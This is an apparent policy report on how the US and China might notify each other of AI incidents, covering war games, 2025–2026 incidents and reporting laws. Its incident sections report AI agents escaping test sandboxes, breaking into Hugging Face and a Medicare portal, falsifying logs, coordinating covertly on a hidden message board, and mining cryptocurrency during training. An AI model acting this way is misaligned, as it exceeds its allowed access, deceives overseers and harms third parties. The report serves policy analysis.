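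People seem more cautious when their own side uses the AI. In the other experiment, experts were less likely to take military action if AI had analysed the intelligence than if humans had. Whyte found something similar in two large simulations with military and policy professionals, according to Virginia Commonwealth University. Participants had no AI, an AI adviser, or an AI with authority to make decisions. Those with AI in charge hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence, while those who used it as a tactical aid behaved much as people do in a traditional crisis. If the minister's staff used AI to trace the intrusion, she might therefore wait for confirmation, and a notice with server addresses would give her staff something to check.

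These attitudes may not last. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that people tend to overrate a new technology at first and may underrate it later, before their expectations match what it can do. The effect on accident claims is hard to predict. A minister who thought AI agents were highly reliable might not believe that one had acted unintentionally. One who had seen many failures might readily believe it but no longer be willing to excuse it.

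Researchers have also studied how the public assigns responsibility. For *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three experiments on a representative sample of Americans. They varied how much autonomy a weapon had and measured, among other things, how much people blamed drone operators for a mistake that killed civilians. *Algorithmic Aversion?* examines whether the risk of accidents, and doubts about who would be held responsible for them, affect attitudes to autonomous weapons. These experiments measure support, trust and blame, not decisions to retaliate. They are still relevant to how a government words a notice, because attributing an accident to an AI agent may sound like an attempt to avoid responsibility.

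### A blockade that made no sense

RAND, an American research organisation, ran a war game for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. The game set China against the United States and its Asian allies, with all of them using many autonomous weapons. It showed how hard it can be to interpret an action that a machine has chosen, although the game was not about a malfunction.

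The Sasakawa Peace Foundation published Junichi Fukuda's account of the moves in the game. China's AI sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players were bewildered and saw no point in it. After the blockade failed, China turned to submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of their unmanned aircraft. Nobody had died by then, and the Chinese side may have thought it was taking little risk. The Americans and Japanese then sank a Chinese submarine with its crew aboard. China answered with a missile attack on both fleets, which withdrew. The American players said they would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers next.

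RAND's researchers concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. They also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a conflict. China could have told the Americans that software had picked the port, but the blockade would still have been deliberate, since China meant to put pressure on Japan. An incident channel would need some way to handle events like this, where a government intended the operation but not the odd form it took.

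Fukuda cautions that the results of war games depend on who plays. The game also had no version without autonomous weapons for comparison, so the players might have escalated anyway.

### When one's own weapon misfires

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) put its players on the side that had made the mistake. The 214 participants, in 48 teams, came from universities, the armed forces, intelligence and other parts of government. They advised the American president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan, where Chinese maritime militia boats were crowding an American carrier group. The American navy had a new AI defence system that could choose targets and fire on its own.

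Each team first recommended rules for using the system. The researchers told each team, at random, that the system assessed threats with either 70–85% or 95–99% accuracy, and that its crew had either basic or thorough training. Neither accuracy nor training had a detectable effect on the recommendations. In the second move, the president had authorised the system regardless of the team's advice, and it had fired on the militia boats and killed many of their crew. All the teams learned that it had not performed as intended.

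Some teams then read that China was outraged but had called for calm and pulled its boats back. Others read that Xi Jinping had secretly told officials that the time was ripe to take Taiwan, and that China was asserting control over the surrounding sea and airspace. The teams' responses depended on which version they read. This matters for notification because an explanation is only one of the things a government considers after an accident. A government that thinks its rival wants a war may spend the first hours preparing to defend itself instead of writing a candid message.

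Teams could choose from a list that included military action, economic punishment, cyber operations and "diplomacy". The list had no separate option for telling Beijing that the weapon had malfunctioned, so a team that ticked "diplomacy" might have meant an apology or a warning. The teams also described their plans in their own words, and researchers could use these descriptions to count how many proposed an explanation.

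Of the teams that chose an aggressive action in the first move, 94% chose one again in the second, as did 65% of the teams that had first chosen a de-escalatory action. But the researchers' "aggressive" category includes gathering foreign intelligence and preserving the status quo, so not all of the 65% were calling for an attack. The lack of a detectable effect from accuracy and training is weak evidence that neither matters, because there were only 48 teams. If 24 teams read each accuracy figure and half of one group favoured letting the system fire automatically, the share in the other group would have to be about 37 percentage points lower for a standard statistical test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

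Lamparth and colleagues also gave the game to three language models. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The players in the models' simulated discussions hardly disagreed, and describing them as strict pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. These models are now old, so the results are a poor guide to current ones. Research on models in such crises has continued, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* describes a King's College study as one of scores of similar projects.

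*How AI could make wars go nuclear*, by a journalist who took part, describes a later game at Stanford's Hoover Institution in which participants played Chinese leaders facing a crisis caused by an AI-enabled defence system. The players were congressional-style staffers and China specialists in Washington, so the game could only show how Americans think Beijing would react.

### China or a runaway agent?

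In the exercise closest to the hospital case, the players did not know at first who had attacked them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise, which RAND ran in four two-hour sessions from the spring of 2025. The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former American officials and the rest analysts, played the president's senior national security advisers after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles.

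Players wanted to know whether China was responsible because their response depended on it. If it was, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall any Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. They did not think they could do both. Fear of further attacks also made them favour more aggressive responses, so a believable message from Beijing might have mattered a great deal at this stage.

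A week later in the game, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world. In all four sessions, they then said cooperation with other countries, including China, was vital. They wanted a back channel to China on rogue AI, set up before any crisis, and a way to tell an accidental attack by an agent from a deliberate one.

However, the players learned the truth from the people running the game and had no reason to doubt it. A real government would have to rely on its own investigators or on a rival with an obvious motive to lie. The players also did not know who owned the agents. They might have been less willing to cooperate if the agents had come from a Chinese company, which Beijing might have had to admit in a real notice.

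Players in one session pointed out that such widespread agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications. An incident channel could therefore fail, or carry forged messages, in the kind of emergency governments had built it for. Players also identified measures they thought worth taking regardless of who was to blame, such as isolating suspect data centres and better protecting military communications. A rival that saw only the military measures might mistake them for preparation for war, so even the victim of an incident could have reason to notify rivals of its response.

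Later exercises have reached more people. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), another report in the RAND series, covers ten sessions, with 119 participants in total, on a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members in an AI crisis. The European sessions add some views from outside the United States, but all three countries are US allies, and allies have less reason than rivals to suspect that an accident was an attack.

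### An experiment that would test notification

Participants in these studies lose nothing by retaliating or by trusting a liar. Comparisons between groups can still be informative if all participants are a little too bold or too cautious. But a real minister would be blamed for believing a false notice, which gives her a reason for doubt that participants lack. Experiments may therefore make notices look more effective than they would be in practice.

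Most of the participants are also American. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* criticizes earlier experiments on autonomous weapons for the same reason. Public surveys can cover more countries, and *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) examines support for military AI in nine. But Chinese officials would be hard to recruit and might not answer candidly.

A direct test could use the hospital intrusion. Some respondents would read that an AI agent had broken in during a company's test, and others that a human employee had. One group would hear nothing from the other government, a second would receive a bare statement that the intrusion was an accident, and a third would receive a notice with times and server addresses that matched the hospital's records. Some notices would arrive before the hospital discovered the intrusion and others afterwards. The group that heard nothing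 would learn about the intruder from the hospital's investigators and would not be told that the intrusion was an accident.

The researchers would ask respondents how likely they thought a deliberate attack was and how they would respond. If claims that are easy to make whether or not they are true carry no information, as Fearon's argument predicts, the bare statement should change the answers little. If the detailed notice lowered suspicion but not retaliation, respondents would probably be punishing carelessness. Respondents should also rate how capable and how careless the sender seemed, which would give a rough measure of how much a sender loses by revealing an accident. The Center for Strategic and International Studies varied similar information in crisis games it ran in early 2023. Its *Algorithmic Stability* describes how the organisers varied what experienced players knew about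 a rival's use of AI.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in retaliation from 50% to 40%, such a test would need nearly 400 people in each group, or about 1,200 for the three kinds of message. Testing whether a notice reduced retaliation by 10 points less for an agent than for a human would require roughly twice as many people per group. Surveys of the public can reach these numbers, but surveys of officials rarely can.

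A survey also cannot show how often governments would lie, because the researchers write the notices. To study lying, researchers could have pairs of players compete for real money. One player would learn privately whether an intrusion was an accident or an attack, and decide whether to send a notice, true or false. The other would decide whether to retaliate, and both would lose money if the second player retaliated over an accident. Over many rounds, researchers could see whether false notices became more common as players came to trust them, and whether checkable details slowed that increase. They could then repeat the game with a few retired American and Chinese officials playing their own governments, to see whether people with experience of the rivalry trusted each other's notices less.

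## Who was told of the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026, and when

AI companies have had to explain several real intrusions since late 2025. Their messages were not notifications in the strict sense, because no government sent one to a rival, and the victims were mostly other companies or friendly governments. The dates still show how long it can take before anyone can send a notice.

Delays in the table run from the start of each event. A dash marks a step without a firm date.

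| Incident | Event | Developer learned of it | Victim or its government told | First public account | Event to notice | Event to public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July, by the victim | 9 days | 5 days |
| OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | 18 June 2026, US time | By 12 August | 10 September | By 24 September | 84 days | About 14 weeks |
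| OpenAI agent, New South Wales | About 1 October 2026 | — | Within 48 hours | By 6 October | 2 days or less | Within about a week |
| OpenAI agents, US government sites | — | — | — | 25 September 2026 | — | — |
| Anthropic models, three organisations | From April 2026 | — | — | 30 July | — | 91–120 days for the earliest |
| Google, Gemini test | May 2026 | — | — | September | — | 93–152 days |
| Alibaba, ROME agent | — | During training | No outside victim named | December 2025 | — | — |

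Anthropic said on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. Google confirmed in September that an incident had occurred during a test of its Gemini model in May. The Hugging Face incident appears to have been disclosed the fastest of the large cases, but only because the victim found the intruder itself.

### Hugging Face went public before OpenAI knew

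According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, agents taking a hacking test began escaping their isolated environment on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alarm alerted OpenAI's staff to strange activity inside the company's own network, but they did not connect it to Hugging Face until the next day. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, they made the connection when they asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that it had already done so.

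If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company and Beijing had asked Washington on 17 July whether Americans were behind the attack, a US official could have called OpenAI, passed on an honest denial, and then had to withdraw it three days later. Beijing might well have concluded that the denial was a lie. It would have been safer for Washington to say that it did not know yet.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signals that OpenAI missed and that could have alerted it sooner. In May, its agents had started leaving each other messages in a shared software store, and some had used the store to reach the internet. An alarm on 27 June led staff to a hacking test whose agents were doing this, but the staff advised that the test could continue. Staff shut the store down on 5 July after finding that agents had taken control of it. Tests resumed on 7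 July, and agents got out again the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of the messages. A law that requires a company to report what it knows would therefore have to specify whose knowledge counts as the company's.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian case has the fullest record, because a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets them out in order. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

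After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began reviewing old tests, and by 12 August its security team had recorded the breach. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff opened the message the following afternoon and, after a weekend, confirmed on 15 September that the flaw was real. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

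The prime minister's office heard of the breach 92 days after it happened, counted in Australian time. For the first 54 days, apparently no one at OpenAI or in Canberra knew of the intrusion. For the next 29, OpenAI knew but the Australians did not. For the last nine, the message was inside the Australian government but had not reached the people who would have to answer for it. A legal deadline could have shortened the second period. It would not have shortened the first, which needed better monitoring, and would have done little about the last, when the message needed to go to a more suitable recipient.

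The email itself was a reasonable notice. OpenAI explained in general terms how its model had got in, said that the model had read parts of program files and left a small test file on the server, and reported no evidence that it had reached patient records. OpenAI also offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But it described all this as a "security vulnerability", which is what members of the public report to such an address, so a busy reader could have missed that an American company was admitting to a break-in.

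OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had waited because "we wanted to understand more of the facts" first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he told the hearing staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical people to tell. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes the lesson he drew, that it is "better to inform, even with partial information". The 1986 nuclear convention already allows such partial first reports.

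#### Blame for the event and blame for the delay

Australian politicians were angrier about the delay than about the intrusion. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI*). The inquiry's chair, Jo Briskey, called the episode "utterly unacceptable". Albanese later described the hack itself as minor, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, and the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

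The delay also reflected badly on an ordinary meeting between Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman. They met about a week before the email, when OpenAI's security team had known of the breach for about three weeks. It is unclear whether Altman knew. The tabled messages show that Australian government staff worried that OpenAI might publish before they were ready.

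Australia never had to ask whether the United States had attacked it, but a rival state would have had to. If the portal had been Chinese and its defenders had noticed the intruder in June, they would have seen it try to get into one health agency, break into another, read internal files and leave a file behind. A spy preparing a larger operation might do much the same. The US government did not know about the intrusion then, so it could not have explained it. When an explanation came, the 29 days between 12 August and 10 September would have been the hardest part to excuse, because a suspicious government could assume that the Americans had spent them agreeing on a story.

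The email would have looked much better if the defenders had noticed nothing. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without it, so the chance of detection was low. By the break-even rule, a sender that cared only about its own losses would probably have kept quiet. Even this late and badly addressed message was fairly good evidence of an accident, as is any notice that arrives before the victim suspects anything.

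OpenAI says it now monitors models in training as they run, and Kwon said this had let it alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. The quick notice is encouraging, but it is a single case, and the company had strong reason to be quick with a friendly government that was already holding an inquiry.

### When outsiders find the traces

Some incidents became public because outsiders investigated them. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents took over a German wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI acknowledged this on 5 September, after Reuters had reported it, and said that such incidents needed more transparency. It also promised a framework for reporting them, according to MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026). By then, its security team had known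 about the Medicare breach for more than three weeks, but OpenAI did not write to Australia for another five days.

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used two websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and data from the Census Bureau in unexpected ways. It had found no sign that the agents had entered accounts or seen non-public information. The same day Transluce, a research laboratory, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had made a crude, unsuccessful attempt to hack a Department of Education website. Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026) adds that Transluce found suspicious activity at other federal agencies and in five states, some of which it could not clearly attribute to OpenAI.

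Like Transluce, a rival government's investigators could hold traces that the developer has not yet found in its own logs. If a notice mentioned two intrusions and the rival knew of a third, the sender would seem to be hiding it. The sender could reduce this risk by saying that its search was continuing and asking what the rival had seen.

The number of messages could be a problem too. OpenAI had told dozens of organisations by 25 September and more than 100 by the hearing in October. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* lists the company's reasons for writing to someone. Its models may have bypassed a security control, made an online service less available, or harmed a site in some other way, for instance by posting clutter that people must clean up. OpenAI stresses that a message does not necessarily mean there was a security incident.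 This threshold is sensible for a company that wants website owners to fix weaknesses, but it would be far too low for messages between governments.

### A Chinese paper and an accusation against China

The best-known Chinese case appeared in a long technical paper that researchers linked to Alibaba published in December 2025 about ROME, an agent they had trained. In one passage they reported that during training ROME had used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency and had opened a connection to an outside computer, without being told to do either. The cloud system's firewall raised the alarm, and the researchers at first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as an outside intruder. A foreign hospital affected by an agent could make the same mistake.

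As far as the paper shows, the agent harmed nobody abroad, so no rule triggered by cross-border harm would have applied. The researchers published anyway, presenting the episode as a finding about safety in training. This gave American developers a useful warning, and no government had to admit to a failure. But the press paid little attention to the passage until March 2026, and a foreign government could not count on finding the next such passage in time.

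On 13 November 2025, a month before the ROME paper, Anthropic said that hackers almost certainly sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool to spy on about thirty organisations and had got into a few. It called the group GTG-1002. Anthropic said it had detected the campaign in mid-September, about two months before the announcement. It told the affected organisations and the authorities while it investigated. China's embassy in Washington denied involvement. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had left out the technical traces that would have let others check its account.

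Anthropic had an obvious reason not to ask Beijing first, since asking privately would have warned a state-sponsored group that it was being watched. This left Beijing with a public accusation to deny. If the hackers had been a criminal gang, a private enquiry like those the 1971 nuclear agreement allows might have produced some help.

The accusation may also affect how Chinese officials read later admissions. Within nine months, Anthropic had announced one set of intrusions as Chinese espionage and another, by its own models, as mistakes in testing. The evidence was different, because human operators had picked the targets in the first case. But an official in Beijing who distrusted Anthropic would still notice that the company had classified both sets of intrusions itself.

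### What the long reports gave away

On 20 July OpenAI could have written a short notice about the Hugging Face incident, giving the dates and the credentials, stating that agents in a test had acted without orders, and confirming that the test had stopped. Five weeks later the company published a 37-page report. METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI systems, published another 91 pages the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

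Much of what the reports added was embarrassing. A short notice would have left out the messages in May, the alarm in June and the decision to let the test continue, from which a rival can learn how the company handles warnings. Other details concerned capability. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had meant them to have. OpenAI called the attack the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without permission. The model mainly responsible was an unreleased prototype, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as similar in scale to a model the company was already selling. A rival developer could infer that it did not need a much larger model to get similar skills.

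The reports also explained intent better than a first notice could have, though their explanations differ. Fortune (2026) wrote that the agents were looking for answers to their test in Hugging Face's data. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved rather cautiously. This was perhaps the most reassuring evidence, since it came from the victim. None of the three explanations suggests a human attacker, but a government that had put one of them in its first notice might have had to correct it.

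METR and Redwood saw records that no rival would have seen, so they were something like the confidential intermediary discussed earlier. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, which left out the missed warnings and the company's response. A suspicious reader would want to know about both.

There is no publicly known case of anyone using the reports to attack OpenAI or Hugging Face, but this is limited evidence that such reports are safe to publish. OpenAI had told the maker of the flawed software about the weaknesses and helped it test the repairs, so some of the most dangerous details were no longer useful. Only a few months have passed, and a competitor that had learned from the reports how to make its agents cooperate would be unlikely to say so.

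The visible uses of this information were defensive or political. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because Hugging Face had made it search its old tests. Anthropic disclosed its three intrusions nine days after OpenAI's first announcement. It told the Australian inquiry that it had since searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for attacks on Australian government sites and found none. Companies were learning from each other's failures, as nuclear operators do, and so were politicians, whose questions OpenAI had to answer in Sydney.

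### What companies must tell their own governments

OpenAI wrote to Australia voluntarily. The main rules that might have required it or another developer to report are recent. The last column of the table shows when a report would have been due if each rule had applied to the Medicare breach and the reporting period had started on 12 August.

| Rule | In force | Who receives the report | Deadline | Medicare breach |
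|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger | 27 August |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 15 August |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | August 2025 | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days under the code | 17 August |
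| China, cybersecurity incident measures | November 2025 | Cyberspace authorities, sector regulators or police | 1 to 4 hours for most operators | 12 August |

All these dates fall well before 10 September, but the breach would probably not have met most of the triggers that require a developer to report a "critical safety incident" under SB 53. Theft of model weights (the files that make up a trained model) and loss of control count only if death or injury results. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, which means an event on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. The remaining trigger requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agent on the Medicare portal took some statistics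 and hurt nobody. The Hugging Face agents falsified logs, so their case comes closest to meeting the last trigger, though lawyers could argue about every part of its definition.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought its definitions close to those in California's law. The main difference is New York's shorter reporting deadline, which helps little with events that fall outside both laws' definitions, as most of those in the first table do.

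The European rule is broader. The AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code of practice, a voluntary guide that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets specific deadlines. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It may send an initial report and fill in the details later. A hospital break-in would probably qualify as a serious breach. But the Act mainly concerns models on the European market, so it is less certain to apply to an unreleased prototype, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

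China has by far the shortest deadlines. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report an incident, and most other network operators have four. The rules cover incidents at or above a set severity, such as one that exposes the personal data of a million people or causes a direct loss of five million yuan. These thresholds mostly concern damage to networks, data and the public in China, so a Chinese company might have nothing to report if its agent broke into an American hospital while the company's own systems kept running. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 includes AI security incidents in the government's disaster preparations, but it gives tasks to officials and sets no separate deadline for AI developers.

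None of these rules requires the authority that receives a report to tell a foreign government. SB 53 allows but does not require California to pass reports to the federal government, and sets no deadline for doing so. California could receive a report about the hospital on the fifteenth day and not pass it on, while American diplomats truthfully told the minister that they knew of no such test. During these incidents, no US federal law required developers to tell the federal government about them.

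On 10 November, Australia's government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare breach, but it published neither the findings nor the full report. One recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including when a model misbehaves but harms nobody. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this recommendation creates no duty yet and sets no start date. According to Head Topics, companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties, which would give them less reason to delay.

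A rule of this kind would let the victim's government hear from the foreign company without waiting for that company's own government. It works only if the company has something to lose in the victim's country. OpenAI does business in Australia and sent a senior executive there to apologise. It does not offer its services in mainland China, so the Chinese government has no similar leverage over it and would probably have to hear from the US government.

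## The US–China incident channel and the designs proposed for it

The American and Chinese governments have promised to tell each other about AI incidents. As of early December 2026, neither appears to have announced which events it would report or which office would send and receive the messages. The promise came out of three meetings between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in seven months, and officials described it differently at each stage.

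### What the two governments agreed

Trump visited Beijing in May. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). His statement did not mention incidents. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, instead described a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as criminal groups. Karson and Koh report that Bessent expected discussions to begin within four to eight weeks.

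Bessent and the trade official Jamieson Greer met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York on 20 September. Bessent told reporters that the United States had suggested a way there for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026). China's commerce ministry later called the meeting the first dialogue on AI and said that it took place within the existing trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

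Trump and Xi approved the idea in Washington that week. In separate statements on 25 and 26 September, the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) notes that the American account also had the two sides agreeing to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese statement still called it AI. According to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*, neither government explained what would count as an incident, how the channel would work or who would use it.

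In a New York speech on 10 November, Bessent described the agreement as a direct channel for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This would help prevent accidents, but it is separate from reporting them.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The White House had not published its own account when Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* appeared. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting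 with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their contents and no timetable for negotiating them.

Bessent added that the presidents had agreed to keep a human involved in any major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included this. The understanding could make some accidents harder to report, because a government whose autonomous weapon attacked by mistake would have to admit both the accident and a possible breach of its president's word.

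The September statements included a promise to hold another round of the dialogue in November. According to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, the round was set for 27 November and officials were preparing it within the trade consultations. It is unclear whether they met. A meeting would have created a working channel only if the officials also agreed on what would trigger a notification, named contacts and assigned staff.

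### Who decides that an incident is serious

Bessent's first wording covered threats to national security and his second covered serious incidents, while the Chinese statement referred simply to AI incidents. The difference matters in the hospital case. An American official might sincerely think that one foreign hospital's records had nothing to do with national security. The minister in the other country would disagree, because ambulances there are driving to the wrong side of town and the minister doesn't know who the intruder is.

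Huxiu's Chinese column *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) describes the main unsettled question in the talks as who judges whether a threat is serious, and whether one side can set the threshold alone. It presents China as insisting on reciprocity so that the United States does not control what counts as serious.

Outside specialists have suggested clearer triggers. Paul Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would produce notices sooner, at the agent's first login, but far too many of them. OpenAI alone had written to more than 100 organisations by October 2026. Chan's would produce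 fewer because it waits for harm, but a frightened government may make its worst decisions before anyone has measured that harm.

The two could be combined. A government would report unauthorised access by an AI agent to systems on an agreed list, such as hospitals, power grids, banks and military networks, and would report access elsewhere only if it caused serious harm. Neither side would have to judge what the other considers a threat. The list would reveal little, since each side already knows that the other cares about its own power grid. Intelligence agencies might still object, because an agreement to treat these systems as sensitive could make their own intrusions look worse.

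The channel's host is also undecided. Bessent and He lead the talks, so for now the officials who handle tariffs also handle AI. These officials meet often, which is an advantage over a hotline that nobody has used for a year. But a trade dispute could interrupt the channel, and either side could offer to restore it in return for a concession on something else. An accident would have come at a bad time on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, when the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced chips and Beijing threatened countermeasures. Treasury and trade staff would also need engineers to help them understand a notice.

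### Designs from Washington's think tanks

The early proposals were mostly about weapons. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, American specialists in military technology, proposed an international autonomous incidents agreement modelled on the 1972 naval agreement. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, notes that the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the American government, also suggested one. Such an agreement suits incidents like a drone flying too close to a warship, but it would do little about an incident involving a company's AI agent in a hospital. The workshop that Shoker and colleagues reported on in 2023 considered a broader set of measures, including crisis hotlines, incident sharing and published descriptions of what a model can do.

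Ruhl's proposal covers both civilian and military systems. He suggests either a new line or an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on the existing ones, and his model is the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. In one of his examples, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the American military wants to tell the Chinese that the drone's actions are unintended. In another, China learns that an AI system from a third country has begun accumulating money on stock markets and trying to enter critical infrastructure. The second example is unusual because the government that calls is not the one whose system has failed.

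He also suggests advance notice of major training runs and new military AI systems. This would reveal much more than an accident notice. Notice of a training run can show how much computing power a company has and when its next model will arrive, but it doesn't reassure the rival about any particular event. If an incident agreement required such notice, both governments would have a reason to reject the entire agreement.

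Karson and Koh propose a narrower channel that would be voluntary, bilateral and civilian, and would carry only technical facts. The State Department could run the American side with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models under agreements with the main American developers. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI and oversees security checks on models before release. They think civilian offices would be less vulnerable than military ones when relations deteriorate.

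The proposal includes three tiers of use but does not specify what each would require. It would also keep the channel in regular use between emergencies. Besides testing the connection, the two staffs could practise with invented incidents, agree on Chinese and English terms for "agent" or "contained", and find out whether their forms leave out essential information.

Godek and Elmgren, writing for the same think tank, propose a standing forum instead, called the AI Risk and Incident Dialogue. Its members would develop shared definitions, exchange information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Subgroups would include engineers, companies and cybersecurity officials, from both military and civilian bodies. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world.

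| Proposal | Trigger | Host | Form | Military or civilian | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 agreement | AI incidents, undefined | Undecided; finance and trade officials lead the talks | Political promise | Undecided | Unmentioned |
| Ruhl | Accidents and unexplained behaviour | A new line or existing hotlines | Agreement modelled on 1971 | Both | No separate provision |
| Karson and Koh | Danger to life or property that needs an urgent, large response | State Department and CAISI; foreign ministry and cyberspace regulator | Voluntary notices | Civilian | Mostly outside the definition |
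| Godek and Elmgren | Shared definitions to come | Coordinating group with subgroups | Standing dialogue | Both, with separate channels | Suited to routine exchanges |

The last two proposals are more complementary than competing. A channel needs a duty officer immediately, even though a dialogue can spend months on definitions. Karson and Koh themselves suggest placing the channel within or beside the dialogue that the presidents agreed to in May.

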